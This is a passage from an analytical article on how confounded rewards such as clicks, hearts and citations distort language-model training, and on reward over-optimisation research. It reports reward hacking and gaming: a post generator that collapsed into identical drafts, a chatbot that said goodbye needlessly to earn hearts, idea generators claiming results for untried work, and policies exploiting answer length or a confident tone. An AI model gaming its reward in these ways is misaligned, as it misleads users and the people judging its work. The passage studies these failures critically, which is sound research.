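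This test leaves out the main danger, which is that a conversation's subject can help predict its reward. Han and colleagues chose at random which replies to keep, so the subject of a conversation was unrelated to whether its reply was the better one. In real use, hearts are concentrated in conversations about bonding with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing.

Hearts also tend to come at the end of conversations. Han and colleagues report that people often use them to finish on a warm note, though they do not say what share of hearts fall on the last reply. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. A plausible explanation is that the end of the conversation causes both:

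farewell ← conversation ending → heart

The reward model takes up to ten turns of the conversation as input, so in principle it can detect when the conversation is ending and avoid giving the farewell too much credit. But chatbots rarely say goodbye in the middle of a conversation, so the data probably contain few examples of how people react to this. The hospital records of sepsis had a similar gap.

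Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot, varying only the weight of predicted hearts in the reward. They also rewarded all three for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They then tested each version on at least a million prompts from live users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart rate | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 0.72% |
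| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The chatbot drifted towards warm farewells. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and when one user typed gibberish, it repeatedly said goodbye.

However, the word "bye" explains little of the rise in hearts. It appeared in about two more replies per hundred in the third version than in the baseline. If each of those extra replies was twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would raise the heart rate by about 2%, but the actual rise was 28%. Farewells without the word may have added more. Much of the gain probably came from a more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues found by reading replies and by using sentiment-classification software. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support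 and casual chat.

Shorter conversations could also have raised the metric, because the trial measured hearts per prompt. Suppose 100 conversations contain ten replies each, and users give one heart in total. If the chatbot's farewells cut each conversation to eight replies and users still gave one heart, the rate would rise by 25%, from 0.1% to 0.125%. In this case the farewells would themselves raise the metric by shortening conversations, an extraneous cause that the chatbot controls. Han and colleagues report that the length of replies hardly changed, but they do not report the number of replies per conversation.

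One reason for choosing hearts as the reward was that people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. A 10-percentage-point increase in the rate at which a new user gave hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. But people who enjoy chatting with an AI may both give more hearts and return more often, so making the chatbot better at earning hearts might not make anyone more likely to return. The live trial could have tested this, but its published results do not include return visits.

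### Subtracting an account's average

Walter, the system that writes Bluesky posts, also learns from data in which the audience varies. Krishnan and Evans hold the subject fixed to some extent by choosing news articles first and then collecting different people's posts about each one. But those people have very different numbers of followers. To allow for this, Krishnan and Evans calculate each post's engagement as

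9 × reposts + 4 × replies + likes,

then subtract the average engagement of the account's last five posts with links.

Subtracting an account's average gives its average post a score of zero, but large accounts still dominate. Suppose one account averages 1,000 and another averages 10. A post 20% above the large account's average scores 1,200 − 1,000 = +200, while a post that gets three times the small account's average scores only 30 − 10 = +20. Subtraction would work if a large audience added a fixed amount to every post's engagement, but if it multiplies engagement, it also magnifies the difference between a good post and a bad one. Dividing by the average would give scores of 1.2 and 3, which puts the small account's post ahead, though division has its own drawbacks.

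The later steps preserve the large account's advantage. Walter's software rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the scores in the log range from 0 to +200, the large account's post gets a weight of 1 and the small account's post gets 0.1. Because Walter multiplies similarity by weight, an exact copy of the small account's post would get 0.1 from that post, while a draft with a similarity of 0.2 to the large account's post would get 0.2.

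A single viral post can also distort an average of five. If four posts scored 10 and one scored 1,000, the average is 208. If the account's next post scores 100, ten times its usual level, subtracting the average leaves −108. Accounts with no earlier posts get a baseline of zero, so all their engagement counts as success, even if they brought a large following from elsewhere. Krishnan and Evans acknowledge that differences in audience and time of day remain after the subtraction.

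Walter also had problems unrelated to popularity. About 100 steps into the first training run, it began writing eight identical drafts for each article, with little more than the title and a link. Krishnan and Evans call this reward hacking. The algorithm compares each draft's reward with the group's average, and identical drafts all score exactly the average, so the model learns nothing from them. Krishnan and Evans also found that large penalties for faults such as repetition had outweighed the rewards for good posts and pushed the model towards bland, safe text.

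There is little evidence about whether the finished system works. Krishnan and Evans tested a small language model on six prompts before and after training. The number of complete responses rose from four (67%) to six (100%). The rating for "engagement quality" rose from 3.1 to 4.7 out of 5, but nobody posted the drafts, so the rating was a judgement about likely engagement. One draft that they count as a significant improvement announced new iPhone features as though Apple had written it. They describe the results as qualitative observations and leave the comparison of training with and without the subtraction to future work.

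### What pairing achieved

The four systems dealt with extraneous causes in different ways:

| | What the designers held fixed | What could still mislead the model | Live result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdLlama | Image, title and targeting | Differences in who saw each text | Clicks up 6.7% |
| PushGen | The video | Celebrity names and striking numbers | Clicks up 14.1% on replaced notifications |
| Training on hearts | Nothing, though the reward model reads the earlier conversation | Hearts at the end of conversations | Hearts up 9.7% or 28% |
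| Walter | The article, and each account's average engagement | Larger swings in engagement on large accounts | None |

Pairing texts about the same item removed the most obvious sources of misplaced credit for AdLlama and PushGen, because a famous brand or a popular video could not make one text look better than the other. The task itself also prevents both systems from raising their click rates by moving to a more popular topic, since someone else chooses the item they write about.

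It is unclear how much pairing contributes. Meta compared AdLlama with a model that had only imitated examples, so the 6.7% gain reflects the whole effect of reinforcement learning on clicks. A direct test would train two models that differ only in whether their reward model learned from pairs or from separate click rates. Neither company reports such a test. The best evidence for pairing is that Jiang and colleagues found their paired reward model better at ranking similar texts.

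AdLlama's popularity feedback was also limited, because the model trained once on texts people had written. Jiang and colleagues suggest training future versions on the results of AdLlama's own texts. This would let the model test new ideas, but the texts that the delivery system had favoured earlier would shape what the model learned next.

None of the live trials measured whether the people who clicked or gave hearts were better off. The published results also don't cover whether ads led to purchases or whether notifications described their videos accurately. Han and colleagues came closest to an independent check, because they also scored their chatbots with a separate reward model trained on expert annotators' judgements of helpfulness. On a fixed set of prompts, the average helpfulness score fell from 1.53 for the baseline to 1.46 for the version with a small weight on hearts, and to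 1.28 for the version that earned the most hearts.

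## What does a language model learn when it is rewarded with citations?

A researcher who cites a paper has usually found some use for it, which makes a citation more deliberate than a click or a heart. But merit is only one cause of citations. Papers in large fields have more potential readers, older papers have had more time to collect citations, and famous authors and fashionable topics attract attention regardless of quality. Citations also show the Matthew effect, in which papers that already have many citations are more likely to gain new ones. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a theory of this cumulative advantage in 1976. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research since then, which finds that recognition goes disproportionately to work and authors that already have it, and that readers concentrate on a literature's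 established canon as it grows.

A model that proposes research ideas cannot change when a paper appears or who its authors are. Age and reputation can therefore mislead it only through past data, when citations they caused are credited to a paper's idea. But if the model can choose its field and topic, it can raise its expected citations by choosing popular ones.

### Predicting which paper has more citations

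Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of language model in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. One kind, the judge, predicts which of two papers has more citations. The other, the generator, proposes research ideas and learns from the judge's verdicts.

Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it is expected to receive, and scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with high potential impact. Under this definition, citations a paper receives because its topic is fashionable count as much as any others. Popularity is an extraneous cause of citations only if the designers want something beyond citations. Tong and colleagues apparently do, since they hope such systems will speed up scientific discovery.

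Their data came from 2.1 million papers posted on arXiv, a public archive of research papers, up to the end of 2024. They paired papers from the same subcategory with similar dates, and kept a pair only if the more cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own total. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics. The matching removes much of the effect of field size and age. It removes less of the effect of topic and reputation, because the papers in a pair share only a subcategory and an approximate date, whereas Meta's paired texts came from the same advertisement.

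The judge reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of the two papers, reasons in writing, and picks one. In training, it gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In testing, Tong and colleagues show it each pair in both orders and count its answer as correct only if it is right both times. A judge that guessed at random would score 25%, and one that always picked the first paper would score zero.

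Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter judge on 1,000 new pairs from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much more general model from OpenAI, scored 81.6%. The accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter judge rose from 58.1% to 77.3%. These test pairs were easier than many of the training pairs, because the two papers in each had to differ by at least 32 citations and by at least 50%.

Remembering famous papers is not the main reason the judge scored well. Training raised the larger judge's accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4% on papers from September to December 2025, which appeared after the release of the model Tong and colleagues started from. Some of what the judge learned also carried over between fields. A version trained only on computer science improved from 64.4% to 70.9% on physics.

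### Did the judge learn merit or popularity?

Tong and colleagues ran two controlled tests. The first used 541 pairs of papers from the same quarter and subcategory, with both papers linked to the same computer science professor. The second used 245 pairs from the same subcategory and year whose titles and abstracts were similar in meaning. The trained judges beat their untrained versions by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points on these sets.

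Prestige and broad topic therefore cannot explain everything the judge learned. They may explain some of it, since the judges gained more on the main test (13.0 points for the larger judge and 19.2 for the smaller one). That comparison is rough, because the pairs in the professor test could differ by as few as 12 citations. Papers by the same professor can also differ in prestige, since one may have a famous co-author or come from a large company project. Neither test holds both author and detailed topic fixed.

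A bigger problem with using the judge as a reward is that Tong and colleagues applied these controls to the test pairs but not to the training pairs. Suppose a judge gives a paper two points for a sound method and three for reading like the work of a famous laboratory. On pairs from the same laboratory, both papers get the three points, so the judge decides by method and does well. But a generator trained against this judge gains more by imitating the famous laboratory than by improving its methods. The controlled tests therefore show that the judge learned something besides prestige, but not that prestige has no effect on its scores.

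Part of every gain may also come from answering more consistently. An answer counts only if it is right with the papers in both orders, so a model that learns to ignore the order will score higher even if it doesn't understand the papers any better. This clearly mattered for the smallest model, which scored 5.3% before training, far below a coin toss. It probably mattered less for the largest model.

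Tong and colleagues also tested the judge on outcomes other than citations, including the Altmetric score, which tracks mentions in social media, news, policy documents, patents and blogs. On 599 pairs, the larger judge improved from 78.1% to 86.3%. We would expect this improvement if the judge had learned popularity, since the Altmetric score measures attention and not quality. But the judge could also have improved by learning merit, because good research attracts attention too.

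The other outcome was the scores that reviewers gave to papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The larger judge improved from 76.8% to 88.5% on 611 pairs. Reviewers are supposed to assess the work itself, and they do so before most of its citations arrive, so this result is evidence against the view that the judge learned only popularity.

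But the test was easy, because Tong and colleagues kept only the top and bottom tenth of each year's papers by rating. The typical pair differed by 6.1 points on a 10-point scale. One pair consisted of a theoretical paper on graph neural networks, rated 10, and a paper on building a list of emotional words in Amharic, rated 0. The judge could get this right by knowing which topics the conference's reviewers like. The result is good evidence that the judge can separate the best submissions from the worst, but weak evidence that it can recognise the better of two decent papers on the same subject.

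The judge's written reasoning suggests that it uses popularity. It isn't given authors' names, but abstracts often reveal who wrote them. The judge correctly predicted that Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models would have more citations than a paper on a tool for extracting information from documents, and its written reasoning included the report's "brand power". Tong and colleagues present this as a success, which it is for predicting citations. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but a judge that can identify Google's products has an easy way to predict citations without evaluating the research.

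One small outside test has examined whether the judge's preferences resemble those of researchers. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which proposals seven quantum researchers would prefer. They adapted each of several judges to each researcher with 15 comparisons, then tested it on 10 more. Tong and colleagues' judge scored 0.644 after this adaptation, compared with 0.583 for a general-purpose judge, 0.667 for one that assesses proposals against written criteria, and 0.693 for Fan and colleagues' own. Training on citations may therefore help somewhat, but 70 test comparisons are too few to rank these judges with confidence. The quantum researchers also sometimes made opposite choices between the same two proposals.

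### Training a generator on the judge's verdicts

The generator receives the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes eight ideas for follow-up papers, each with a title and abstract. The 4-billion-parameter judge compares every idea with the other seven, and an idea's reward is the share of those comparisons it wins. An idea that wins five gets 5/7.

All eight ideas follow the same paper, so that paper's popularity cannot make one look better than another. But the ideas can differ in topic, because the instructions allow the generator to move to other fields or to "introduce entirely new problems and approaches". If the judge favours popular topics, the generator can win by switching to one, even when the judge's predictions are perfectly accurate. The generator is then choosing the extraneous cause, which here is the topic's popularity.

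One published example looks like a mild case. The starting paper was about teaching language models financial reasoning. Before training, the generator proposed a model that detects missing financial data and requests it. After training, it proposed one that keeps learning from live market data. Tong and colleagues had three other language models pick the better idea, and all three chose the second. Gemini 3 Pro praised its "trending, scalable methodologies", and GLM-5 praised its fit with current research trends. The second idea could still be better research, since a trendy idea can also be useful.

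The same three evaluators, voting by majority, compared the trained generator's ideas with those of the same model before training. Tong and colleagues also trained a generator with an ordinary language model as the judge, one that had never learned from citations. The larger generator won this often:

| | Starting papers from the training period | Later starting papers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the citation judge | 81.5% | 83.0% |
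| Trained with the ordinary judge | 73.0% | 70.5% |

A generator that had not improved would win about 50% of the time, so most of the improvement came from optimising against a language model's judgments. Learning from citations added 8.5 to 12.5 points.

Like the judge, the evaluators predicted which paper would have more citations, so the win rates show that the generator learned to write abstracts that other language models predict will be cited more. The three evaluators are good at this on real papers, where their majority vote was right 84.4% of the time. But real abstracts usually report experiments that took place, while the generated ones report results for ideas nobody has tried. One reports that its method finds correct answers that the original model could not reach. It makes sense for a judge trained on real abstracts to reward strong results, but the generator can claim them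 without running any experiments.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the ideas experimentally. This matters because language models' overall judgements of ideas don't always predict how good the resulting research is, as Fan and colleagues point out.

### Does fixing the research goal help?

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) object in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* that Tong and colleagues' judge compares papers with different aims. They argue that this makes the judge sensitive to surface cues, such as the phrasing of results or the popularity of the topic. The judge also learns only which paper won, not by how much.

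Their remedy is to hold the research goal constant. They used a language model to extract two descriptions from each paper, one of its goal and one of its idea for reaching that goal, leaving out the results. Their reward model uses both to predict which of five citation classes the paper belongs to. The generator then writes four ideas for a given goal and learns from how the reward model scores them relative to one another.

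Giving the reward model a paper's goal as well as its method could help in the same way as adjusting for account popularity when comparing writing styles. If a fashionable method appears mostly in papers on popular goals, a reward model given only the method will credit the method with citations that the goal brought. A reward model that is also given the goal can compare methods among papers with similar goals.

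Kale and colleagues extract one goal and one idea from each paper, so their data do not show how several ideas fared for exactly the same goal. The reward model has to infer this from papers with similar goals. If nearly every paper on a goal used the fashionable method, the data would contain few alternatives to compare it with.

Kale and colleagues sort papers into classes by average citations per year, using the same cut-offs for all of computer science. A paper with fewer than 5 citations a year is in one of the two lowest classes, and a paper with 40 or more is in the highest. They balance their sample across publication years and classes but do not adjust for subfield, so an ordinary paper in a crowded area can rank above an excellent one in a small area. The yearly average also penalises work whose importance takes years to emerge, because it treats citations as if they arrived steadily.

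This brings back only part of the problem. The generator cannot switch to a popular goal, because Kale and colleagues choose the goal, and any bonus the goal adds equally to all four ideas cancels out when the algorithm compares them. But the generator can still add fashionable techniques to its ideas. If the reward model has not fully separated methods from goals, it will overrate those techniques. If the techniques do attract citations, the reward model will be right to predict citations for them, whether or not they are the best way to reach the goal.

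The shared cut-offs could also weaken the training. The reward depends only on the predicted class, so if a goal is so popular that all four ideas fall into the highest class, they get identical rewards and the generator learns nothing from comparing them. The same could happen if a goal is so obscure that all four fall into the lowest class.

The reward model predicted the exact class 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 without special training. To test the generator, Kale and colleagues took 7,472 goals from papers it had not been trained on. Three OpenAI models judged whether each generated idea was impactful relative to the idea in the original paper. The table gives the percentage of ideas they judged impactful.

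| Evaluator | Before training | After imitating real papers | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.66 | 27.30 | 50.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.60 | 59.53 | 81.80 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.45 | 4.80 | 19.90 |
| Majority vote | 30.66 | 26.61 | 51.66 |

All three evaluators preferred the ideas from reinforcement learning, so the direction of the result is fairly secure, but its size is uncertain because the most generous evaluator approved four times as many of these ideas as the strictest. Some of the gain may come from greater detail, since Kale and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning made the ideas more concrete, with named components and training steps. One of their samples from the trained generator also included state-of-the-art results on two benchmarks for a system nobody had built, even though results had been left out of the training data.

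The main results do not include a generator trained with a reward model that ignores the goal, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 30.66% to 51.66% came from fixing the goal and how much would have come from any reward based on citations.

### Rating papers by their future citations

Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, use citations to train a reviewer instead of a generator. Their aim is to help editors notice papers that reviewers undervalue. The model reads a machine learning paper, writes a review and gives a rating r from 1 to 10. They convert the paper's citation count c into a target rating,

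target = min(10, c / 5),

and then calculate

reward = 10 − 1.8 × |r − target| + bonus,

where the bonus is 4 if the paper has more than 150 citations and the model rates it at least 7. For a paper with 20 citations, the target is 4. A rating of 4 earns the full 10, and a rating of 7 earns 4.6. For a paper with 200 citations, a rating of 10 earns 14.

The cap keeps a few famous papers from dominating, since every paper with 50 or more citations has a target of 10. Rasool and colleagues say that they do not normalise by field, so a paper on language models and a paper on a small theoretical problem get the same target if each has 50 citations, even though that count may be routine for the first and exceptional for the second. They account for age by counting citations over the two years after publication, but they collected the counts in December 2025, before papers published in 2024 or later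 had had two full years.

ReviewGuard was tested on the 1,000 most cited papers that one conference had rejected and another venue later published. The correlation between its ranking and the citation ranking was 0.776, compared with 0.492 for human reviewers' ratings. ReviewGuard rated 10.2% of the rejected papers that became highly cited at least 7 out of 10, while human reviewers rated 1.8% that highly.

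This comparison favors the model, because nobody had asked the human reviewers to predict citations. The model also gave higher ratings. It rated the 1,000 papers 6.08 on average, while the reviewers rated them 5.11, and it rated even the least cited tenth higher than the reviewers did. Higher ratings alone would bring more papers above 7 but would not improve the ranking. The ranking could have improved because the model learned which topics were about to become popular. All five papers that Rasool and colleagues list as examples of its successes are about language models or models that combine language with images. This is consistent with a preference for a popular topic, though five chosen examples are weak evidence.

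ReviewGuard cannot change the topic of the paper it is rating, so it cannot choose the extraneous cause as an idea generator can, but authors can. If editors relied on its ratings, researchers would have a reason to write papers that it rates highly. Rasool and colleagues warn that misuse could encourage people to chase citations and reinforce existing biases.

### When language models choose the citations

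Researchers increasingly use language models to draft papers, including the parts that discuss earlier work. The models' preferences can therefore affect which papers get cited, and so the data used to train later models.

Alemohammad and colleagues measured these preferences in 11 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They took 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors' names, changed the years, and hid the journals and citation counts. Each model wrote 120 short reviews or position pieces. For each piece, it saw 30 papers picked at random and could cite at most 10.

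The most cited tenth of the papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of the citations, depending on the model, compared with the 15.6% expected if the models had chosen at random. Each model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although it had seen each paper about 30 times. The models largely favoured the same papers, with an average correlation of 0.65 between their preferences. They tended to prefer work on core methods and theory to applied work.

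The preferences came mainly from the content of the abstracts. When Alemohammad and colleagues moved the titles and abstracts to different records, the preferences moved with them, and rewording the abstracts made almost no difference. It is unclear whether the models learned researchers' past citation habits or developed a shared idea of what a citable paper looks like.

Eight human experts did the same task for 53 of the prompts. Their combined choices were close to random, with 18.9% of citations going to the top tenth, compared with 18.7% by chance. So the models' preferences are not simply what any expert would conclude from the abstracts. However, one expert made most of the choices, and a group of people with different tastes can look random even if each person has firm preferences.

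These shared preferences could create popularity feedback. Suppose two papers have equal merit, one on a core method and one on an application, and each gets 20 citations chosen by people. Language models then add 15 citations to the methods paper and 3 to the applied one, for totals of 35 and 23. The gap is 12 citations, or 34% of the larger total, so Tong and colleagues would include the pair in their training data and label the methods paper as better. A generator trained on such labels would propose more methods papers. If people carried out those proposals and language models cited the results, the next citation data would seem to confirm the preference.

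Nobody has observed this whole loop. Tong and colleagues trained their judge on papers published before 2025 and have not retrained it on how its own ideas were received. Alemohammad and colleagues studied only one topic and did not measure which of a model's suggested citations authors keep. They also ran an experiment that added the models' own papers to the pool over 12 rounds, but being cited never made a paper more likely to appear again. The models agreed much less about those generated papers (a correlation of 0.20) than about the real ones (0.68). If that holds elsewhere, the models' shared preference would affect citations to human research more than citations to model-written research.

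## Does the harm grow as the policy is optimised harder?

The scores of Meta's AdLlama kept rising after its texts had become repetitive or irrelevant, and Meta's chatbot became less helpful as its designers put more weight on hearts. Both cases suggest that the harm grows with further optimisation. Designers who use a confounded metric can avoid some failures by stopping early, but misplaced credit can do harm from the first step of training.

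### Measuring over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how the true reward changes as a policy optimises a proxy. Having people judge answers at every stage of training would have been too expensive, so they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of those pairs, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold score. Their GPT-3-family models are now long out of date, but researchers still use the method.

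They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In both cases they measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the gold score closely followed

gold score = d(α − βd),

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly the improvement wears off. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so each value of d corresponds to a number of answers. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

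| d | Answers to choose from (n) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | about 147 | 1 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 |

The gold score peaks at d = 2, and all the benefit is gone by d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results well up to n = 60,000. The last row of the table is beyond the range they tested.

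For reinforcement learning, the best-fitting formula was d(α − β log d), which turns down more gradually. Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised.

Larger proxy reward models did better. With reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every size of proxy, while β fell as the proxy grew. In the best-of-n example, halving β to 0.125 would move the peak out to d = 4 and double its height to 2. More training data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of policy. The one with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

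They also found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. The policy stopped sooner on the same curve, but its gold score at any given KL distance was no higher. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It finds that performance grows roughly in proportion to

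√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. More optimisation helps until K reaches about log M, and after that only more data helps. The data requirement is steep, because doubling log M means squaring M. Leaving constants aside, a designer with 100,000 comparisons would need 10 billion to make twice as much divergence worthwhile. This law has a plateau where the older one has a decline, but under both, optimising past the limit gains nothing.

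*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes similar declines in direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on people's choices without a separate reward model. In some runs, the decline began before the first pass through the training data was complete.

### Why the curve cannot identify a confounder

Of the four variants of Goodhart's law, the regressional one gives the simplest prediction. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, with everything measured from its average. Selecting answers with proxy score x then gives an expected gold score of

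x × (variance of gold) / (variance of gold + variance of noise).

This is less than x but always rises with it. Noise of this kind can therefore explain why the gold score lags behind the proxy, but not why it falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, in which the policy starts to write answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

They did not test causal failure, but they expect it would behave much like the regressional kind in their experiments. Suppose informative answers tend to be both long and good. The proxy learns to reward length, and the policy writes longer answers that are no better. The proxy score rises while the gold score does not, which also happens when a policy selects for noise. A gap between the two scores is therefore no evidence for or against a confounder. Finding one would require changing the length of answers while keeping their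 content fixed.

Their remark applies to a feature that has no effect on quality. In the earlier example, style A harmed quality but the confounder hid the harm. Optimising for such a feature would make the gold score fall.

Gao and colleagues also calculate that retraining the proxy on fresh labels k times along the way would raise the final gold score by βd log k, but the part of the shortfall that depends on α would remain. Fresh data can still cure confounding, because labels for posts in styles the policy had chosen itself would remove the false advantage of style A. The calculation excludes this effect by assuming that α never changes.

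A more basic limit is that these curves cannot show a mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. The gold model stands in for whoever supplies the labels. If the labels are clicks, the gold score corresponds to real clicks, and the experiment measures how far predicted clicks drift from real ones. A policy that switched to popular topics would raise both predicted and real clicks, and its curve would look excellent. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out this mismatch.

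### Answer length as a real case

Length is the best-documented feature that policies exploit. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained language models on three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on a technical question-and-answer site (Stack), and synthetic preferences between conversational replies (RLCD). To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, they grouped answers by length in 20-token intervals and compared the reward before and after training within each group.

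| | Average length before and after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 tokens | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 tokens | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 tokens | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from longer answers. The figures for WebGPT and Stack are rough, because few answers written before training were as long as those written after it. Length accounted for a smaller share of the gain on Stack, perhaps partly because the model's answers there were already near the length limit.

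A second experiment dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. Judges simulated with OpenAI models preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With the learned reward model, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%, so it apparently improved little on rewarding length alone.

The judges may favour long answers, but that would explain only part of the result. The longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, so training for length must have changed the writing in other ways. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to add content to make its answers longer.

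The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly, yet the reward models' scores correlated with length at between 0.55 and 0.72. The models seem to have given length credit that belonged to other features. To the extent that people do prefer longer answers, however, the models predicted the labels correctly, and the policy was raising its reward through a cause of those labels that is extraneous to what the reward was meant to measure.

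Developers have known about length bias for years, but newer reward models still have it, sometimes in the opposite direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a short correct answer, a wrong answer of about the same length, and a correct answer padded to nearly three times the length. A sound reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or padded. All five models had a significant length bias. The oldest favoured padding, but several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove that preference, penalised it so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

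Penalising length during training can also make a model less accurate and more confident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with no length penalty, a moderate one and a strong one. The strong penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, but accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy did not fall in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty caused the drop. Lamparth and colleagues argue that optimisation pressure moved from length to a confident tone, which the reward model also rewarded. Shorter answers may also have left a small model less room to work out the facts.

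According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, the bias also appears in reward models that score reasoning step by step, which give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same. But training against a reward model doesn't always make answers longer. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) scores an answer by how well a model can reconstruct the original instruction from it. Policies trained this way improved on every benchmark tested without a matching growth in length.

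### Why the true reward turns down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall geometrically. Each policy is represented by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and a reward is a direction in that space. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, a policy that starts inside the solid and follows the proxy will at first gain true reward as well. When it reaches a face, it can't continue straight and has to slide along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

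For example, suppose a policy divides its effort between quality, q, and seeking popularity, p, with q + p at most 1. The designers want q, but the metric is q + 2p. The metric rises fastest when the policy adds two units of p for each unit of q.

| | Quality | Popularity | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effort runs out | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/3 |
| End of training | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Once the effort runs out, the policy can raise the metric only by giving up quality for popularity, which it does until no quality is left. If the metric were 2q + p instead, the effort would run out at q = 2/3, and the policy would then give up popularity for quality until q = 1. The angle between the metric and the goal is about 63 degrees in the first case and 27 degrees in the second. A smaller angle makes a decline less likely, though the shape of the boundary also matters.

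Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the decline happens in small simulated environments, such as grids, trees and randomly generated worlds of up to 512 states. They made proxies by mixing each true reward with a second, random reward in varying proportions. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward fell during optimisation in 19.3% of experiments, so a decline was common but not the rule. That rate depends on how they generated the proxies, so it doesn't estimate how often real systems fail.

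Their remedy is to stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below

(length of the proxy's reward vector) × sin θ,

where θ is the largest angle the designers think possible between the proxy and the true reward. In the first example, with θ set to the true angle, this threshold is 2. The metric rises by 2.24 per unit of distance until the effort runs out, and by only 0.71 after that, so the rule stops training at exactly the right point, with quality at its peak of 1/3.

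In the second example, the threshold is 1 and the gain along the boundary is again 0.71, so the rule stops at q = 2/3 even though continuing would have raised quality to 1. It has to stop this early because continuing would have led to a worse result for some other goal at the same angle from the metric. In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

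The guarantee also depends on a reliable value for the angle θ, and it no longer holds if the designers set θ too low. Clicks alone are not enough to estimate the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using an expensive but trustworthy check, such as expert judgement.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that nobody can locate the breaking point of a general-purpose AI system in advance, so developers need a firm limit on how far they optimise it. This is consistent with the early-stopping rule, which works only if designers can already bound the error. They go further and suggest that severe failure is plausibly the default under strong optimisation. That claim rests on theorems about particular kinds of error, and it is an open question whether real rewards have those kinds of error.

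### When quality and popularity pull in opposite directions

Much of the mathematical work on Goodhart's law assumes that the error in a metric is independent of the goal. For popularity this is often false, since popular topics may attract worse writing, or better. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. They write the metric as

M = G + ξ,

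where G is the goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is everything else that moves the metric. They treat optimisation as selection, keeping only the options with a high M.

Suppose G and ξ are normally distributed around zero, with variances a and b and covariance c. The covariance of G with M is a + c, and the variance of M is a + b + 2c, so the expected goal at metric level m is
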